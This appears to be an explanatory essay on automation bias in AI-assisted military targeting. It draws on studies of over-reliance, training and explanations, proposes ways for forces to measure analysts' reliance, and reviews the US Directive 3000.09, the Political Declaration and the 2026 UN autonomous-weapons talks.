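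The pilots benefited because the confidence measure was informative. An overconfident measure, like that of the experimental US Air Force program, would have given them false reassurance. A better system would compare incoming images with those used in testing and warn the analyst of differences, for example that none of the test images showed snow. Its warnings would need to be selective, because people who see mostly pointless warnings have little reason to read the next one carefully. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, though some of those overrides were justified.

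### Refusing, and finding out who was right

An analyst may notice a mistake and still approve the target because refusing is harder than approving. If a refusal requires a written justification and a call to a senior officer, while an approval takes one click, even an honest analyst will probably let some doubtful cases through at the end of a long shift. Requiring a short written reason for both decisions would narrow that gap in effort.

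*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that students in a flight simulation made fewer errors when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A unit that judges its analysts by the number of targets they approve holds them accountable for volume rather than accuracy. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment in a targeting cell, so the evidence that pressure to approve targets weakens checks there is mostly testimony, such as the accounts of Israeli officers whose commanders kept demanding targets.

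Feedback lets people learn which of their doubts were justified. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue that experience produces reliable intuition only where a situation has regular cues and people have a chance to learn them. An analyst who never hears what happened after her approvals may become more confident over the years without becoming more accurate.

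Even from good investigations of past strikes, a reviewer can learn only that some people she approved as targets were civilians, not that some people she refused were fighters, because nobody struck the people she refused. If she hears only about wrongful approvals, she may start refusing too often. A force could partly correct this by continuing to watch a random sample of the people she refused.

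### Training and explanations

Armies often propose training as the remedy for automation bias. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. Warning participants about the bias reduced the number who followed wrong advice, but it did not help them notice problems when the aid gave no alert. Crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so adding a second analyst at the same screen may achieve little.

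Letting trainees experience a machine's failures seems more promising than describing those failures to them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, exposed some participants to rare faults in an aid for running a simulated industrial process. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, although the training didn't eliminate insufficient checking. The experiment had only 24 participants.

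Professional experience gives limited protection against wrong machine suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced readers were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

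Asking the software to explain itself can make over-reliance worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues ran experiments with review texts and law-school test questions, and found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues had reported something similar in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), using a task closer to war, in which participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an unreliable detector. Participants distrusted the detector after seeing it make errors, but learning why it might err made them trust and rely on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

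*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on whether explanations help clinicians recognize a faulty model. The 457 clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases with chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and 11.3 percentage points lower with advice from a deliberately biased model. Adding images that highlighted what the model had used, which should have revealed the bias, recovered only 2.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

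In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that people solving maze puzzles relied less on wrong advice if the explanation made checking it much easier than solving the puzzle themselves. A sentence such as "this man's contacts resemble those of known fighters" gives an analyst nothing to check, but a link to the three intercepted calls behind that claim, with the original audio, would let her discover that the translation was wrong.

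### How a force could measure its own reliance

A force can learn how its analysts treat wrong outputs by adding false targets to their queue. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The false targets should copy mistakes the program has made, since analysts would easily spot crude fakes. They should also use invented names and places, and someone outside the analysts' cell must remove the false targets before any strike list leaves the cell.

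Suppose analysts approve 12 of 100 planted files. Their true rate of approving such files could plausibly lie between about 7% and 20%, so a force that wanted a more precise figure would need to plant several hundred files. It would also have to plant files on genuine targets, because otherwise an analyst could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Testing analysts with planted files probably makes them more alert during the test than after it, because the files give them more mistakes to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search simulated baggage for targets. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An army could use this effect to keep analysts alert by planting files indefinitely.

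Refusal rates are easier to collect, but they are hard to interpret without an estimate of the software's error rate. If 10% of the software's marks are wrong and analysts refuse 1% of all marks, they catch at most one wrong mark in ten. Analysts who refuse 10% could still miss most errors if many of the marks they refuse are correct. Changes over time are also useful. If snow doubles the software's error rate while the refusal rate stays the same, the analysts have probably not adjusted.

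Neither measure shows how much the machine influences an analyst when it confirms a suspicion the analyst already had. To measure that influence, a force could give the same files to two groups of analysts and hide the program's mark from one group. If 20% of the group without the mark approved a certain civilian as a target and 60% of the other group did, the mark raised the approval rate by 40 percentage points.

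Audits of accepted recommendations would show how often real approvals were wrong. The auditors should draw cases at random, because investigating only the strikes that led to complaints would miss victims with nobody to complain for them. Auditors also need fresh evidence, and should reach a conclusion before learning what the first analyst decided. Such audits are possible only if the system records the program's version and score, the data behind the score, and what the analyst opened before approving.

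### The American directive and the Political Declaration

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the commanders and operators who use them. Under the directive, the appropriate level depends on the circumstances.

The directive is strongest on knowing when a weapon is likely to fail. It calls for realistic testing against enemies who take countermeasures, and for training in what the system can and cannot do. Interfaces must be understandable to trained operators and show the system's status. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must stop or request further operator input, which is a more reliable safeguard than a warning someone might overlook.

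The directive sets no minimum review time, requires no second source of information and does not protect an operator who refuses. A bigger limitation is that it governs weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so a program that only recommends targets to an officer appears to fall outside it. The records failure at Minab could therefore have happened even if every weapon used there had fully complied. According to Lyngaas, American law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the targeting process they may use AI.

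The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers military AI in general and is not legally binding. It says states should train the people who use or approve military AI systems to understand the systems' capabilities and limits, make judgements that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

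The declaration is one of the few official texts to name the bias, but the experiments suggest that the usual training would achieve only part of what it calls for. An officer who has learned to question a program's recommendations may still be reassured when it flags nothing, as some Centcom staff apparently were with Maven. A state could meet the provision with either a lecture or weeks of practice on a system that fails without warning. The declaration also calls for rigorous testing and for methods that defence personnel can audit, which would support audits of the software but not necessarily of the people using it.

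### The United Nations text

The expert group on autonomous weapons adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the report as non-binding and says Washington sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

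Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the text adopted at the talks affirms the need for human control and judgement to comply with international law. But states removed its references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. The July draft had required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, and the ICRC had urged states to keep that requirement. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft that the group received only on 3 September, a day before it adopted the text. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

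Some of the four deleted words matter more than others. Without "reliability", those provisions don't encourage a state to learn the error rate its users need to know. Traceability would have helped investigators reconstruct a mistaken strike and tell users about it. The loss of explainability may matter less, because explanations often increase misplaced trust.

The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, gave a more favourable account to the meeting that prepared the Review Conference. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the text specifies how people exercise control and judgement. He added that its measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. An army could hardly meet that requirement without realistic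 tests, so the text may still require, in weaker form, some of what the deleted words demanded.

States already disagree about what they accepted. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated shortly before adoption that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. Under either position, a state could describe a 20-second approval as human judgement.

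The text also covers only weapons that can engage targets themselves. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterised them as systems able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Like the American directive, it would not cover Lavender or Maven when they only present names and places to a person.

The Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*,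 relaying Reuters, says that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Any one of the three could have blocked it, because the convention works by consensus.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement that leaves a binding treaty possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. For at least the next two years, the quality of human checks will depend mainly on existing law and each army's own requirements.

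### Do slower checks cost lives?

Soldiers have a serious objection to thorough human checks, which is that they take time. The American colonel John Boyd described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side has an advantage. A rocket launcher that escapes during a review may kill people an hour later, and their deaths matter as much as those caused by a mistaken strike.

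The objection is right in some situations. Suppose a program marks 100 vehicles as launchers, and five of them are buses with eight passengers each. A ten-minute check would catch four of the buses and save 32 people. If the delay let ten launchers fire and each killed two people, the check would save 12 lives overall. If each killed five, it would lead to 18 more deaths overall. The law allows for this, since what is feasible depends partly on military considerations.

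But much of the hurry in targeting, as before the Minab strike, comes from a long list and too few people, not from a target about to move. An army can get through the list faster by adding analysts, without shortening any check. It can also reserve its fastest procedures for launchers and incoming missiles. Gary Corn, the former legal adviser, thinks the Pentagon has chosen differently, and told Lyngaas that its approach is to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors".

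When an operator has only seconds to act, as when a missile is approaching a Patriot battery, no rule can give them time to investigate. The useful check comes earlier, when a commander decides whether to leave the battery in automatic mode, given how many friendly aircraft are nearby.
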